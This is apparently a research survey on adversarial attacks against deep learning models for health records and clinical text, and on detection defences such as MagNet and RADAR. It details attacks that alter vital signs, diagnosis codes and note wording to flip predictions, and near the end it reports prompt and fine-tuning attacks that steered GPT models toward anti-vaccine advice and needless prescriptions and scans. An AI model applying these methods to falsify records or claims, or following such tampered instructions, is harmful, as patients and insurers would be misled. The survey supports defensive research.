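# Defending deep learning models for health records and text against adversarial examples: empirical and certified methods

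## Sequential records, text and adversarial examples

Deep learning models are neural networks with many layers of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit known examples. An electronic health record (EHR) is a patient's digital history, which contains measurements over time, diagnosis and drug codes, and written notes. Researchers have built deep learning models that use EHRs to predict whether a patient will die in hospital or return after discharge, and insurers use machine learning to screen claims. A model that is accurate on ordinary records can still err when someone makes a small, deliberate change to the input. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Most early research on adversarial examples dealt with images. Records and text are sequences, so they need different forms of attack and defence.

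### What the models receive

For intensive-care patients the usual input is a table of hourly measurements. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks on Deep Predictive Models*, prepared one with 48 rows, one per hour, and 19 columns: six vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and thirteen laboratory tests, such as sodium, creatinine and lactate. That makes 912 numbers per patient. The last three rows might look like this, with invented values and an asterisk on entries that nobody measured:

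| Hour | Heart rate (beats/min) | Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Lactate (mmol/L) | Creatinine (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 92 | 118 | 2.1* | 1.3* |
| 47 | 95 | 114 | 2.1* | 1.3* |
| 48 | 101 | 109 | 2.6 | 1.3* |

Sun and colleagues filled such gaps with the patient's own average for that measurement. They replaced outliers, cut long stays to the last 48 hours, padded short ones at the front with a placeholder value, and rescaled every measurement to between 0 and 1.

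Records that span years are sequences of visits, and each visit is a set of codes, such as 278.00 for obesity in the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9). The model receives each visit as a long row of zeros with a 1 at the position of each code present. A note is a sequence of words or word fragments, and software turns each one into a vector (a list of numbers) before the network processes it.

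Research in this field often uses three types of network. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what stays in the summary, so early events can still affect the output many steps later. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. The difference between the input and the rebuilt version is called the reconstruction error. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, computes a vector for each word from all the words around it. Google trained it to fill in hidden words in a large body of text, and users train it further for their own tasks.

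Most of the medical experiments use MIMIC-III, a database of critical care patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016), in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, count 38,597 adult patients and 49,785 hospital admissions between 2001 and 2012, with a hospital mortality of 11.5 percent. The database holds roughly hourly vital signs, laboratory results, ICD-9 codes and free-text notes. To get access, researchers take a course on protecting human subjects and sign a data use agreement. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, is larger, with 94,458 intensive-care stays according to *M3*, a paper on querying clinical data through language models, but it draws on the same hospital.

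### The definition, with three small examples

Let x be the clean input, y its true label, F the classifier and d a measure of distance. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if

d(x, x′) ≤ C and F(x′) ≠ y,

where C is the largest change allowed. Wang, Tang and colleagues, in *RADAR*, use essentially this definition for the hourly table, though elsewhere in the same paper they require F(x′) ≠ F(x) instead. The two agree whenever the model classifies the clean record correctly. They part when it does not: a record that the model already gets wrong satisfies the first definition with no change at all. All the inputs x′ that the attacker may submit in place of x form the perturbation set, and the model is robust at x if it gives the right answer on every one of them.

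Take a toy model that scores the risk of death from three rescaled measurements in the last hour:

score = 4 × lactate + 2 × heart rate − 3 × systolic pressure,

and predicts death above 1.6. A patient with values 0.60, 0.40 and 0.50 scores 2.4 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 1.7, so the prediction is death. Lower lactate and heart rate by 0.02 each and raise the pressure by 0.02, and the score falls by 0.18 to 1.52. The prediction is now survival. Lowering lactate alone by 0.03 also works, with a score of 1.58. If the lactate scale runs from 0.5 to 5.5 mmol/L, that is a change of 0.15 mmol/L. A trained LSTM needs more than this, but not a great deal more: Sun and colleagues turned a prediction of survival into one of death for over half of their patients by changing about 3 percent of the entries, some 27 of 912, none by more than 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale.

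Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, describe a hypothetical model that estimates the risk of opioid abuse from the text of a note. The model outputs high risk when the note mentions "back pain" and "chronic alcohol abuse", but low risk when those terms are replaced with "lumbago" and "chronic alcohol dependence". A clinician would take much the same meaning from both versions.

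Their example for codes is closer to actual practice. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the combination, and to bill for the component diseases instead. The illustration replaces the code for metabolic syndrome (277.7) with three others, for hypertension and two disorders of blood fats. Every code on the revised claim is true, and the claim changes from denied to approved.

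### Measuring the size of a change

For numerical inputs the standard measures are norms of the difference δ = x′ − x:

- L1: the sum of the absolute changes, Σ|δᵢ|
- L2: the straight-line distance, √(Σδᵢ²)
- L-infinity: the largest single change, max|δᵢ|

A count of the changed entries, often written L0, goes alongside them. The choice matters, because the measures rank the same changes differently:

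| Change | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Entries changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three measurements by 0.02 each | 0.06 | 0.035 | 0.02 | 3 |
| Lactate alone by 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 |
| One code out, three codes in | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

An attacker limited to a small L-infinity norm makes small changes across the whole table, while a limit on the L1 norm concentrates the changes in a few entries. The L-infinity norm is nearly useless for codes, because adding one code and rewriting the entire history both give a value of 1.

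The simplest measure of a change to a text is the number of words replaced, but it requires both versions to have the same length. Edit distance also works when the lengths differ. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Changing "back pain" to "lumbago" takes one substitution and one deletion, so the edit distance in words is 2. Deleting the first word of a note shifts every later word by one place, so a position-by-position comparison would find changes nearly everywhere, although the edit distance is 1.

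Neither count ensures that an edit preserves the meaning. Replacing "denies" with "reports" in "patient denies chest pain" changes only one word but reverses the clinical fact, and a model that changes its prediction in response is behaving correctly. Many studies therefore give each word a synonym set, which lists the words an attacker may substitute for it. The perturbation set still grows very fast. If ten words in a note have four permitted substitutes each, there are 5¹⁰ versions of the note, nearly ten million, so testing them all is impractical even for a short paragraph.

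### Why methods for images do not carry over

An image attack typically changes every pixel slightly, in whichever direction raises the model's error. For text, an attacker can compute such a direction in the space of word vectors, but a small step along it usually ends at a point that does not correspond to any word.

Measurements are numbers, so small changes are possible, but many of the numbers are not observations. Johnson and colleagues give a mean of 380 laboratory results per admission, over all tests and the whole stay. The 48-hour table has 13 × 48 = 624 laboratory entries, so on average well over a third of them must be filled in, and probably most. These filled entries depend on the real readings. In the excerpt above, suppose the lactate average of 2.1 comes from two readings, 1.6 and 2.6. Someone who changes the second reading to 2.8 in the hospital's system also raises the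 average to 2.2, and with it every filled entry in the column. Sun and colleagues computed their changes after filling and rescaling, when each cell can change independently, so some of the altered tables may correspond to no record that a hospital could hold. The gaps also make defence harder, because, as Wang and colleagues argue, ordinary distances between sparse, high-dimensional records are a poor guide to whether two records are alike.

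The order of the rows also matters, because vital signs in neighbouring hours depend on one another. Different measurements in the same hour are also related, so a normal value can be implausible given the values around it. Some time steps matter more than others. In both studies, most of the change made by the attacks was in the last hours before the prediction, although Sun and colleagues found that a few measurements, including sodium, were more sensitive earlier.

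The idea of an invisible change is the hardest part to carry over from images to records and text. In an image, a limit on the L-infinity norm approximates what the eye cannot notice, but a person reading a chart can see any changed digit or word. The altered record has to be believable and still describe the same patient, and no norm measures that. Sun and colleagues describe an attack that adds hypertension and heart failure to the record of someone who had neither. The change to the vector is small, but the record now describes a new cardiovascular illness. For this reason, they preferred attacks that change few entries.

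### Threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can calculate how each input value affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and either queries the model or builds a substitute, hoping that examples that fool the substitute also fool the target. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) tested both kinds of attack on three medical image classifiers with 88 to 95 percent accuracy on unaltered images. White-box attacks reduced accuracy to zero on all three, while black-box attacks reduced it to 0.01 percent for retinal photographs, 15.1 percent for chest X-rays and 37.9 percent for skin lesions. Their substitute had the same architecture as the target, which favours the attacker.

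An attacker who also knows about the defence can design an attack to get round it, which is called an adaptive attack. Evaluating a defence only against attackers who don't know about it is a weak test.

What an attacker can change depends on where the data come from. Doctors write the notes and billing departments choose the codes, so either can shape those fields without breaking into a system. Bedside measurements come from monitors and nurses, and altering them means tampering with a device or a database. Wang and colleagues add that data could also be altered through outside companies that supply genetic panels or clinical summaries. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues suggest storing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of clinical data when they are recorded, so that an investigator can later detect tampering. This would help detect changes to a recorded vital sign, but not a note whose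 author chose the words to influence the algorithm.

The attacks discussed here change the input to a trained model. Poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data, is a separate problem with its own defences.

### Motives, and the evidence of real attacks

Money is the motive the medical literature discusses most. American providers earn more when insurers accept more codes or costlier ones, and some practise upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service related to the one they performed. The National Health Care Anti-Fraud Association estimates that fraud accounts for 3 percent of US health spending, or over $100 billion in 2019, and other estimates cited in *Procedure code overutilization detection from healthcare claims using unsupervised deep learning methods* go up to 10 percent. Insurers use software to check claims, and *The Evolution of Automated Medical Billing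 With Artificial Intelligence* describes systems that compare clinical notes with the procedures billed. Providers therefore have a reason to care how a model processes their notes.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues add motives that are less clearly dishonest. A physician who is sure that a patient needs an opioid might type phrases known to get past an automated refusal. A company might adjust the data collected after treatment in a drug trial if regulators let an algorithm judge the outcome. In a hypothetical case from the 2018 paper, an insurer alters mildly positive retinal images to avoid paying for surgery.

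As of March 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues knew of no sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, and the Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard institute where two of them worked, said that adversarial examples had yet to make a significant impact outside research. The group did find a great deal of gaming by hand. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson (2019) describes providers who arrive at profitable combinations of codes by something close to guess-and-check. He thinks this already counts as an adversarial attack, if technically "a fairly boring one", because what matters is the adversary's intent rather than how the input was computed. Under the narrower definition, which requires an optimised change to the input, no cases had been recorded by that date. He also considered it unlikely that people would use such attacks to injure patients, because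 pacemaker hacks had been possible for over a decade and few people seemed motivated to carry them out.

The attacks tested in experiments therefore differ from the gaming that has been documented. Many of the experiments alter vital signs to change a mortality prediction, but nobody has shown a real case of this or an obvious way to profit from it. The documented gaming uses true codes in convenient combinations, so a defence that looks for unnatural data may detect little of it.

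### Defences and how to score them

The only evidence for an empirical defence comes from tests against particular attacks. A certified defence comes with a proof that no input in the perturbation set changes the prediction. The proof applies only to that set, so a guarantee against synonym substitution does not cover word deletion.

Evaluating either kind starts with performance on clean data, and in medicine plain accuracy can mislead. Wang and colleagues worked with 3,177 patients who died and 30,344 who survived. Always predicting survival would be right 90.5 percent of the time, while their LSTM was right 89.4 percent of the time. The LSTM was still far more useful, because it found 70 percent of the deaths (its recall) and 54 percent of its death predictions were right (its precision). The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and was 0.60. Another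 common measure, the AUC, is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so random guessing scores 0.5.

For accuracy under attack, consider ten patients, a fixed perturbation set, one particular attack and one method of proof:

| Patients | Clean record | After the attack | Proof that the prediction cannot change |
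|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | right | yes |
| 5–6 | right | right | no |
| 7–9 | right | wrong | no |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | yes |

Clean accuracy is 9 out of 10. Robust accuracy, the share still right after the attack, is 6 out of 10. The attack succeeded on 3 of the 9 patients the model had classified correctly, so its success rate is 33 percent. Certified accuracy, the share both right and certified, is 4 out of 10. It excludes patient 10, whose prediction is certified not to change but is wrong. Patients 5 and 6 withstood the attack but are not certified. A stronger attack might change their predictions, or a tighter proof might certify them. The model's true robust accuracy is between 40 and 60 percent, since the attack gives an upper bound and a valid proof gives a lower bound.

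Detectors flag suspicious inputs instead of classifying them, so they need other measures. The detection rate is the share of altered inputs flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs flagged. Some papers report the clean pass rate, which is 100 percent minus the false alarm rate. Both rates depend on a threshold, and lowering it to catch more altered records also flags more clean ones. The rarer attacks are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If one record in a thousand is altered, a detector with a 90 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false alarm rate will raise, on average, about 50 false alarms and 0.9 true ones per 1,000 records. Staff would then review more than 50 flagged records for each altered one they found.

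## How attackers alter patient records and text

An attacker chooses which entries in a record or words in a note to change, and what to replace them with. Attack algorithms differ in how much access to the model they need and in which replacements they allow. The replacements matter when testing a defence, because a defence that handles the altered records well may still do little against a careful attacker if a clinician would reject most of those records at a glance.

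### Measurements

Sun and colleagues designed a white-box attack on the hourly table. Let y be the model's current prediction and t the opposite one. Before it outputs probabilities, the network computes a raw score (the logit) for each class. The attack searches for the altered table x′ that minimises

max{logit_y(x′) − logit_t(x′), −κ} + λ‖x′ − x‖₁

The first part measures how far the old prediction is still ahead of the new one, and it stops falling once the new prediction leads by κ. Since κ is usually zero, changing a record beyond the point where the prediction flips doesn't reduce this part any further. The second part adds a penalty of λ for each unit of change in the L1 norm.

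Each step of the search moves every entry in the direction that lowers the first part. It then pulls each entry back towards its original value by λ, and restores the entry completely if it had moved by less than that. With λ = 0.01, an entry that has moved by 0.004 returns to its old value, while one that has moved by 0.05 keeps a change of 0.04. Most of the 912 entries therefore end up unchanged. A higher λ leaves fewer altered entries but larger changes in them, and if λ is too high the attack fails. Sun and colleagues tried several values for each patient and kept the altered record with the smallest

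D = √(M² + 2P²)

where M is the largest single change and P is the share of entries changed. Changing 3 percent of the entries by up to 0.15 gives a D of 0.16. Spreading changes of at most 0.05 over 60 percent of the table gives 0.85, so the formula strongly favours attacks on a few cells.

The researchers' main aim was to find out which measurements most need accurate recording. For each cell of the table, they multiplied the largest change made in any patient by the share of patients in whom the attack changed that cell, and then added up the hours. The five highest totals in each direction were:

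| Survival to death | Score | Death to survival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 0.64 | Creatinine | 1.95 |
| Carbon dioxide pressure | 0.61 | Sodium | 1.48 |
| Bicarbonate | 0.57 | Lactate | 0.72 |
| Glucose | 0.51 | Bicarbonate | 0.56 |
| Creatinine | 0.46 | pH | 0.54 |

All of these are laboratory tests, the columns where many values are averages filled in between real readings. Changing a prediction from death to survival was harder than the reverse, yet most of the top scores for that direction are higher, probably because needing a large change raises a score as much as needing a change often. A high score can therefore mean that the model resists small changes to that measurement.

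The changes do not always make medical sense. For one patient, the attack made the model predict death by raising carbon dioxide and lowering creatinine and sodium. High creatinine usually indicates failing kidneys, so a doctor would normally take the lower value as a good sign.

### Diagnosis codes

An attacker can only add, remove or replace a code, because a code is either present or absent and cannot be changed slightly. *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (An, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack called LAVA, which combines a saliency map, an estimate of how strongly each code affects the output, with the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the history counts. LAVA is designed to make few changes. *Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Examples on Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) notes that by default it also avoids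 the codes most relevant to the predicted condition. A reviewer would presumably check those codes first.

LAVA reduced the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, from 0.5 to 0.08. Watson and Al Moubayed, in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, describe this as a fall in accuracy from 50 to 8 percent, but accuracy is a different measure. In their own experiments, they attacked RETAIN, a recurrent network that gives more weight to recent visits. Its accuracy fell from 81 to 43 percent when predicting death in MIMIC-III, and from 73 to 44 percent when predicting hypertension in a Chinese dataset.

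LAVA needs the model's gradients. Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MedAttacker*, assumed that the attacker can only submit records and read the predicted risk. Their attack works as follows:

1. It scores each visit by how much the predicted risk changes when that visit joins the earlier ones.
2. It scores each code by how much the risk changes when the code is removed.
3. It samples a visit and then a code, with high scores making selection more likely.
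4. It tries up to ten codes from the same diagnostic category and keeps the one that moves the risk furthest in the wrong direction.

The attack repeats this over many rounds and uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to favour positions that worked. Random sampling matters because the best single change is not always part of the best set of five.

The tests used insurance claims for heart failure, kidney disease and dementia, with between 9,540 and 12,320 patients in each set. A patient had about 40 visits and more than 160 codes. The attacker could change five codes within 20 visits, or about 3 percent of all the codes. The table gives successful attacks as a percentage of the test set:

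| Target or method | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAttacker on HiTANet | 23.1 | 21.9 | 26.8 |
| MedAttacker on RETAIN | 9.0 | 8.8 | 14.7 |
| MedAttacker on SAnD | 3.5 | 12.9 | 4.4 |
| MedAttacker, average | 11.8 | 14.6 | 15.3 |
| PWWS (a text attack), average | 10.5 | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Random changes, average | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

These percentages understate the attack's success somewhat, because the test set includes patients the model already misclassified. If a model were right for 80 percent of clean records, a rate of 23 percent would mean 29 percent of the patients it had classified correctly. More access also helps the attacker. Against HiTANet on heart failure, the rate rose to 31 percent when the attacker could make 15 changes, or could reach 40 visits instead of 20.

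Ye and colleagues recommend Transformers, the type of network behind BERT, because their attack, MedAttacker, succeeded less often on SAnD than on RETAIN for two of the diseases. The evidence for this advice is weak, since the order was reversed for kidney disease. Against RETAIN, LAVA succeeded for 12.3, 10.9 and 11.4 percent of patients, doing better than MedAttacker on heart failure and kidney disease but worse on dementia. These rates are much lower than the drops Watson and Al Moubayed measured with the same algorithm, so a success rate means little unless readers know the data and the number of changes allowed.

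*SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) studies survival models, which predict the time until an event. The event was acute kidney injury, and the data covered 77,809 patients at one university medical center. The standard measure for these models is the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks in the right order, which is 0.5 for random ranking.

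SurvAttack can remove, replace or add codes. It takes new codes from the same group as an existing code in a medical ontology, a hierarchy of related concepts: ICD-9 for diagnoses and a standard drug classification for medicines. The new code must also have a probability of at least 0.75 of appearing in a record that contains the original. The attack ranks each possible change by

h = ΔF · e^(λs)

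where ΔF is the change in predicted survival time, s is the similarity between the old and new records, and λ now sets how much similarity counts. A neural encoder turns each record into a vector, and s is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The attack makes the highest-ranked changes first. It stops when the predicted time reaches its target, or when an added or replacement code brings the similarity below 0.90, in which case it also undoes that last change.

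The attack lowered the concordance index of four survival models from between 0.62 and 0.71 to between 0.06 and 0.08, almost completely reversing their rankings. About 84 percent of patients were censored, meaning their records ended before any kidney injury. Most comparable pairs swapped places because the attack shortened the predicted times of these patients and lengthened those of patients who did develop an injury. To do this, the attacker must know the actual outcomes and edit 3,549 records. In a test with only the patients who developed an injury, two of the models fell much less, from 0.55 to 0.46 and from 0.55 to 0.41, while the other two still fell to about 0.06.

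### Text

Most attacks on text also begin by ranking. The attacker removes or masks each word in turn and records how much the model's confidence falls, then replaces the most influential words until the prediction changes. Suppose a model gives the note "reports chronic back pain" a risk of 0.80 and flags anything above 0.50. These are invented figures:

| Word removed | Risk | Influence |
|---|---|---|
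| chronic | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| back | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| pain | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The attacker starts by replacing "pain". If the model's score is 0.62 with "ache" and 0.48 with "discomfort", the second replacement is enough to change the prediction. The attack takes a handful of queries and doesn't require knowledge of the model's weights.

DeepWordBug ranks the words, then swaps two neighbouring letters or inserts, deletes or substitutes a single letter. A person can usually still read the word, but the model receives an unknown word or a string of unfamiliar fragments. The version in *TextAttack* (2020), a software library of attacks, allows a total edit distance of 30 characters. In one example from *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment* (2020), a gradient-based attack changed "coronary artery disease, hyperlipidemia" in a patient's history to "conronary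 atery disease, hyperlipdiemia". The share of correct codes among the model's top five fell from 1.0 to 0.2.

PWWS and TextFooler replace whole words. PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning, while TextFooler looks for words with similar vectors. To decide which words to replace first, PWWS weights each word's influence by the damage its best synonym can do, so an influential word without a useful synonym moves down the list. TextFooler filters its candidates by part of speech and by how similar the whole sentence remains to the original.

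How well a defence works can depend on where the attack gets its synonyms. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) compared several detectors and found that FGWS did about as well as the best of them against PWWS but not against TextFooler. FGWS looks up synonyms of rare words in WordNet, which PWWS also uses. Testing against PWWS alone would have overstated how well FGWS works.

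Text-FGM starts from the gradient instead. If g is the gradient of the model's error with respect to a word's vector v, the attack computes

v′ = v + ε · g / ‖g‖₂

where ε sets the length of the step, and then replaces the word with the one whose vector lies nearest to v′. This requires white-box access, and the nearest word may have little to do with the original.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) tested TextFooler on entailment in general English, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and BERT's accuracy fell to between 4 and 10 percent. The sentences averaged only about ten words, so replacing one word changed a large part of the input. The effect was smaller on biomedical text. In *BBAEG* (2021), an attack that appears to be TextFooler changed about 12 percent of the words and reduced BERT's accuracy from 83 to 52 percent on one dataset and from 85 to 59 percent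 on another. The paper's own attack, which also replaces medical terms with alternative names, reduced accuracy to 44 and 54 percent.

### Whether altered text keeps its meaning

A fall in accuracy counts as a model failure only if the correct answer has stayed the same. Two human studies suggest that attacks often change the correct answer or make edits that readers would notice. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two synonym attacks, including TextFooler. The replacements often altered the meaning, and 38 percent introduced grammatical errors. Tightening the similarity limits to match human judgement reduced the attacks' success rate by more than 70 percentage points.

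For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about word-based attacks. They concluded that existing attacks are impractical where humans check the text, and that smaller studies had overestimated attackers' chances of success. The survey did not cover clinical notes. Automated screening of claims may involve no human reader, so clumsy wording would do little to hinder an attack there.

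Limits on how much an attack can change the text vary greatly. *TextAttack* limits HotFlip, a gradient attack, to two changed words and requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between each old and new word. It allows BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to suggest replacements, to change up to 40 percent of the words and requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.2. If a model withstands one of these attacks but fails against the other, the difference may be due only to the limits.

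Two words can score as similar and still have opposite clinical meanings, as "hypertension" (high blood pressure) and "hypotension" (low blood pressure) do. Word vectors are learned from the contexts in which words appear, and these two both appear near "blood pressure", "history of", "severe" and drug names, so their vectors can be close. A part-of-speech filter allows an attacker to swap them because both are nouns, and a sentence similarity score can stay high because the rest of the note is unchanged. The words are also only two letter edits apart.

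Some attacks use word vectors that researchers have adjusted to push opposites apart, but the adjustment relies on lists of antonyms, and a general list may lack clinical pairs. *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training* (2021) used vectors trained on articles from PubMed Central, a medical archive. These vectors cover clinical vocabulary far better, but they still depend on shared contexts, so they can place opposites close together.

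Errors in synonym sets also affect the defences. Suppose a set lists "hypotension" as a substitute for "hypertension". A model certified against every substitution in the set must give the same prediction for both words. If the correct prediction depends on which word appears, as it may when a patient's treatment is at stake, the model must be wrong for at least one of them.

### Whether an altered record describes a possible patient

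For measurements, the obvious check is a set of medical rules. Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, required altered answers to satisfy 247 of them. The target was a system that chooses which questions to ask a patient and then predicts death within four years, using data from a US health survey. The rules fall into several types:

- Bounds: systolic pressure may not exceed 140 below the age of 60, 150 from 60 to 79, or 160 from 80.
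- Correlations: variables that normally move together, such as infection and fever, must continue to do so.
- Conditions: a pregnant patient must be female and between 15 and 50, and a patient with diabetes must have raised glucose.

Liu reports that 97.6 percent of the altered records were plausible by these standards, and that between 33 and 65 percent of attacks succeeded, depending on the method. But the rules are a doubtful measure of plausibility. They would reject as impossible a 45-year-old with a systolic pressure of 155, which is ordinary untreated hypertension, and a patient with normal glucose whose diabetes is well controlled. The correlation rule also cannot show whether a single record is believable, because a correlation coefficient describes a group of patients.

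No fixed set of rules would catch every problem in a time series. A heart rate can be within bounds each hour and still jump back and forth in a way no patient's would. Wang and colleagues tested RADAR against an enhanced attack that tries to keep altered records close to the distribution of real ones.

MedAttacker and SurvAttack both replace a code with another from the same diagnostic group, but codes in a group can describe very different facts. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues give the example of closed and open fractures of the neck of the femur (820.8 and 820.9). The skin is intact in a closed fracture and broken in an open one, so a patient with a single fracture cannot have both. The researchers added the co-occurrence rule to exclude such pairs, but codes that often occur together need not mean the same thing. Many patients with diabetes also have high blood pressure, but the two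 diagnoses are not interchangeable.

In one published example, MedAttacker lowered a patient's predicted risk of heart failure from 0.70 to 0.33 with three replacements. One changed lumbago (lower back pain) to a disorder of the neck. Another changed alcohol abuse at the second visit to alcohol dependence in remission, but left the code for alcohol abuse in place at the third and fourth visits. Each new code is valid and comes from a related category. The record is odd when read in order, but a doctor might attribute this to careless coding.

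SurvAttack most often added a diagnosis of heart attack, which appeared in 12.4 percent of attacks. A patient who has had a heart attack faces a higher risk of kidney injury, so a model that changes its prediction may be responding correctly to a false fact. The similarity score did not prevent these edits. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues had trained the encoder to predict survival, so the score reflects what mattered for that task and is not an independent check on whether the original and altered records describe the same patient.

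### Medical language models, and attacks compared with noise

Doctors introduce errors into clinical text when they misspell words, use ambiguous abbreviations and copy irrelevant passages from earlier notes. These errors fall more or less at random, whereas an attacker looks for the few that change the model's output. In the insurance claims, five random replacements changed the prediction for about 1 percent of patients, while five chosen by an attacker changed it for 12 to 15 percent. Good results on noisy data are therefore weak evidence that a model resists attack.

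Recent tests of medical language models mostly concern noise. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 13 models on 28,800 samples in 15 languages. One test, called adversarial noise, misspells medical terms, mixes languages, inserts irrelevant medical text, uses confusing abbreviations, or combines all four. Despite the test's name, the paper describes these changes as simulations of everyday variation.

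The score measures how similar a model's answer to the altered question is to its answer to the clean one. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA and a version of GPT-4o did best, and small models did worst. Models with extra medical training also did well, particularly in widely used languages. Similarity is a rough guide to safety because an answer with the wrong dose can differ from the right one by a single digit, and two correct answers can use quite different words.

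Another of the tests by Ghosh and colleagues introduces a risk factor, such as a family history of disease, and then states that it does not apply. The answer should stay the same. Similarity scores for three of the models were:

| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.781 | 0.743 |
| MMed-Llama (medical) | 0.657 | 0.573 |
| Phi-4-mini (small) | 0.626 | 0.532 |

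High-resource languages, such as English and Hindi, have much more training text than low-resource ones, such as Swahili and Nepali. The medical model did poorly here, so specialist training did not improve stability in general. The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025, and the rankings may not hold for their successors.

Attackers can also target a medical language model without changing the patient's record. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* tested such attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, using 1,200 patient notes from MIMIC-III. The attacker either altered the hidden instructions that accompany each query or trained the model further on malicious examples. The attacks aimed to discourage COVID-19 vaccination, increase prescriptions of ibuprofen and recommend unnecessary scans. A defence that looks for altered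 notes would not detect these attacks, because the notes remain genuine.

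## Detecting altered records by reconstruction

Only a tiny share of all possible 48-by-19 tables could come from a real patient. An autoencoder trained only on real records learns how measurements relate to one another and across hours, so it should reconstruct other real records well and altered ones badly. A large reconstruction error would suggest tampering. The defender needs clean data but no examples of attacks, which helps in medicine, where researchers have seen few if any real attacks.

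RADAR, which Wang and colleagues published in 2020, applies this idea to the hourly intensive-care table. They adapted it from MagNet, a detector for images.

### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, left the image classifier unchanged and put autoencoders in front of it. For an input x with reconstruction x̂, their first check measures the reconstruction error

E(x) = ‖x − x̂‖ₚ

where p is 1 or 2, giving the L1 or L2 norm. They set the threshold on clean images, so that the check flagged no more than a chosen share of them, such as 0.1 percent.

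A small alteration may leave the reconstruction error small, so a second check compares the classifier's outputs for x and x̂. A clean image and its reconstruction are nearly the same, so the classifier should give them nearly the same probabilities. Meng and Chen found that the probabilities for an altered image and its reconstruction could differ a lot even when the reconstruction error was low.

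The detector in Meng and Chen's MagNet rejects any image that fails a check. A second part, the reformer, reconstructs the remaining images before they reach the classifier. Reconstruction should remove small alterations that the checks missed. The detector works best on large changes and the reformer on small ones, so MagNet is weakest against changes of intermediate size.

They tested ten attacks on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and ten on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. An altered image counted as a success for MagNet if it was either flagged or classified correctly:

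| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy without MagNet | 99.4% | 90.6% |
| Clean accuracy with MagNet | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| Success against the ten attacks | 92.0–100% | 76.3–100% |

When the attacker had full access to the reformer, accuracy fell to about zero. Meng and Chen thought it would be very difficult to defend against such an attacker, and proposed making the defence unpredictable. They trained eight autoencoders and used one at random for each test, which gave an accuracy of 80 to 82 percent on CIFAR-10. An attack prepared for one autoencoder failed more than 90 percent of the time against each of the other seven. The overall accuracy is about what we would expect if the attack always succeeded against the autoencoder it was prepared for and failed 92.5 percent of the time against the others (7/8 × 92.5 = 81). This result assumes that the attacker prepares for only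 one autoencoder.

### How RADAR checks a record

Images have no time order, so Wang and colleagues replaced MagNet's autoencoder with a recurrent one. RADAR processes a record as follows:

1. The encoder reads the 48 hours forwards and backwards, with two LSTM layers in each direction. Its summary of any hour can therefore reflect what came before and after.
2. Two further layers compress the encoder's states into vectors of 16 and 32 numbers, which give the decoder its starting point.
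3. The decoder rebuilds the table hour by hour. An attention mechanism gives it a weighted average of the encoder's states at all 48 hours, with the weights changing from one hour to the next.
4. The mortality classifier scores the submitted record x and the reconstruction x̂.
5. Three checks compare the results with their thresholds, and RADAR flags the record if any one of them is too high.

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖₂ on clean records, plus an L1 penalty on the autoencoder's weights. Wang and colleagues added attention because two short vectors may not hold all the information from a long stay. Better reconstruction does not always improve detection, although they argue that it does. An autoencoder that could copy any table perfectly would rebuild altered records as well as clean ones, so the reconstruction error would not differ between them. Attention makes copying easier because it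 lets the decoder bypass the narrow part of the network.

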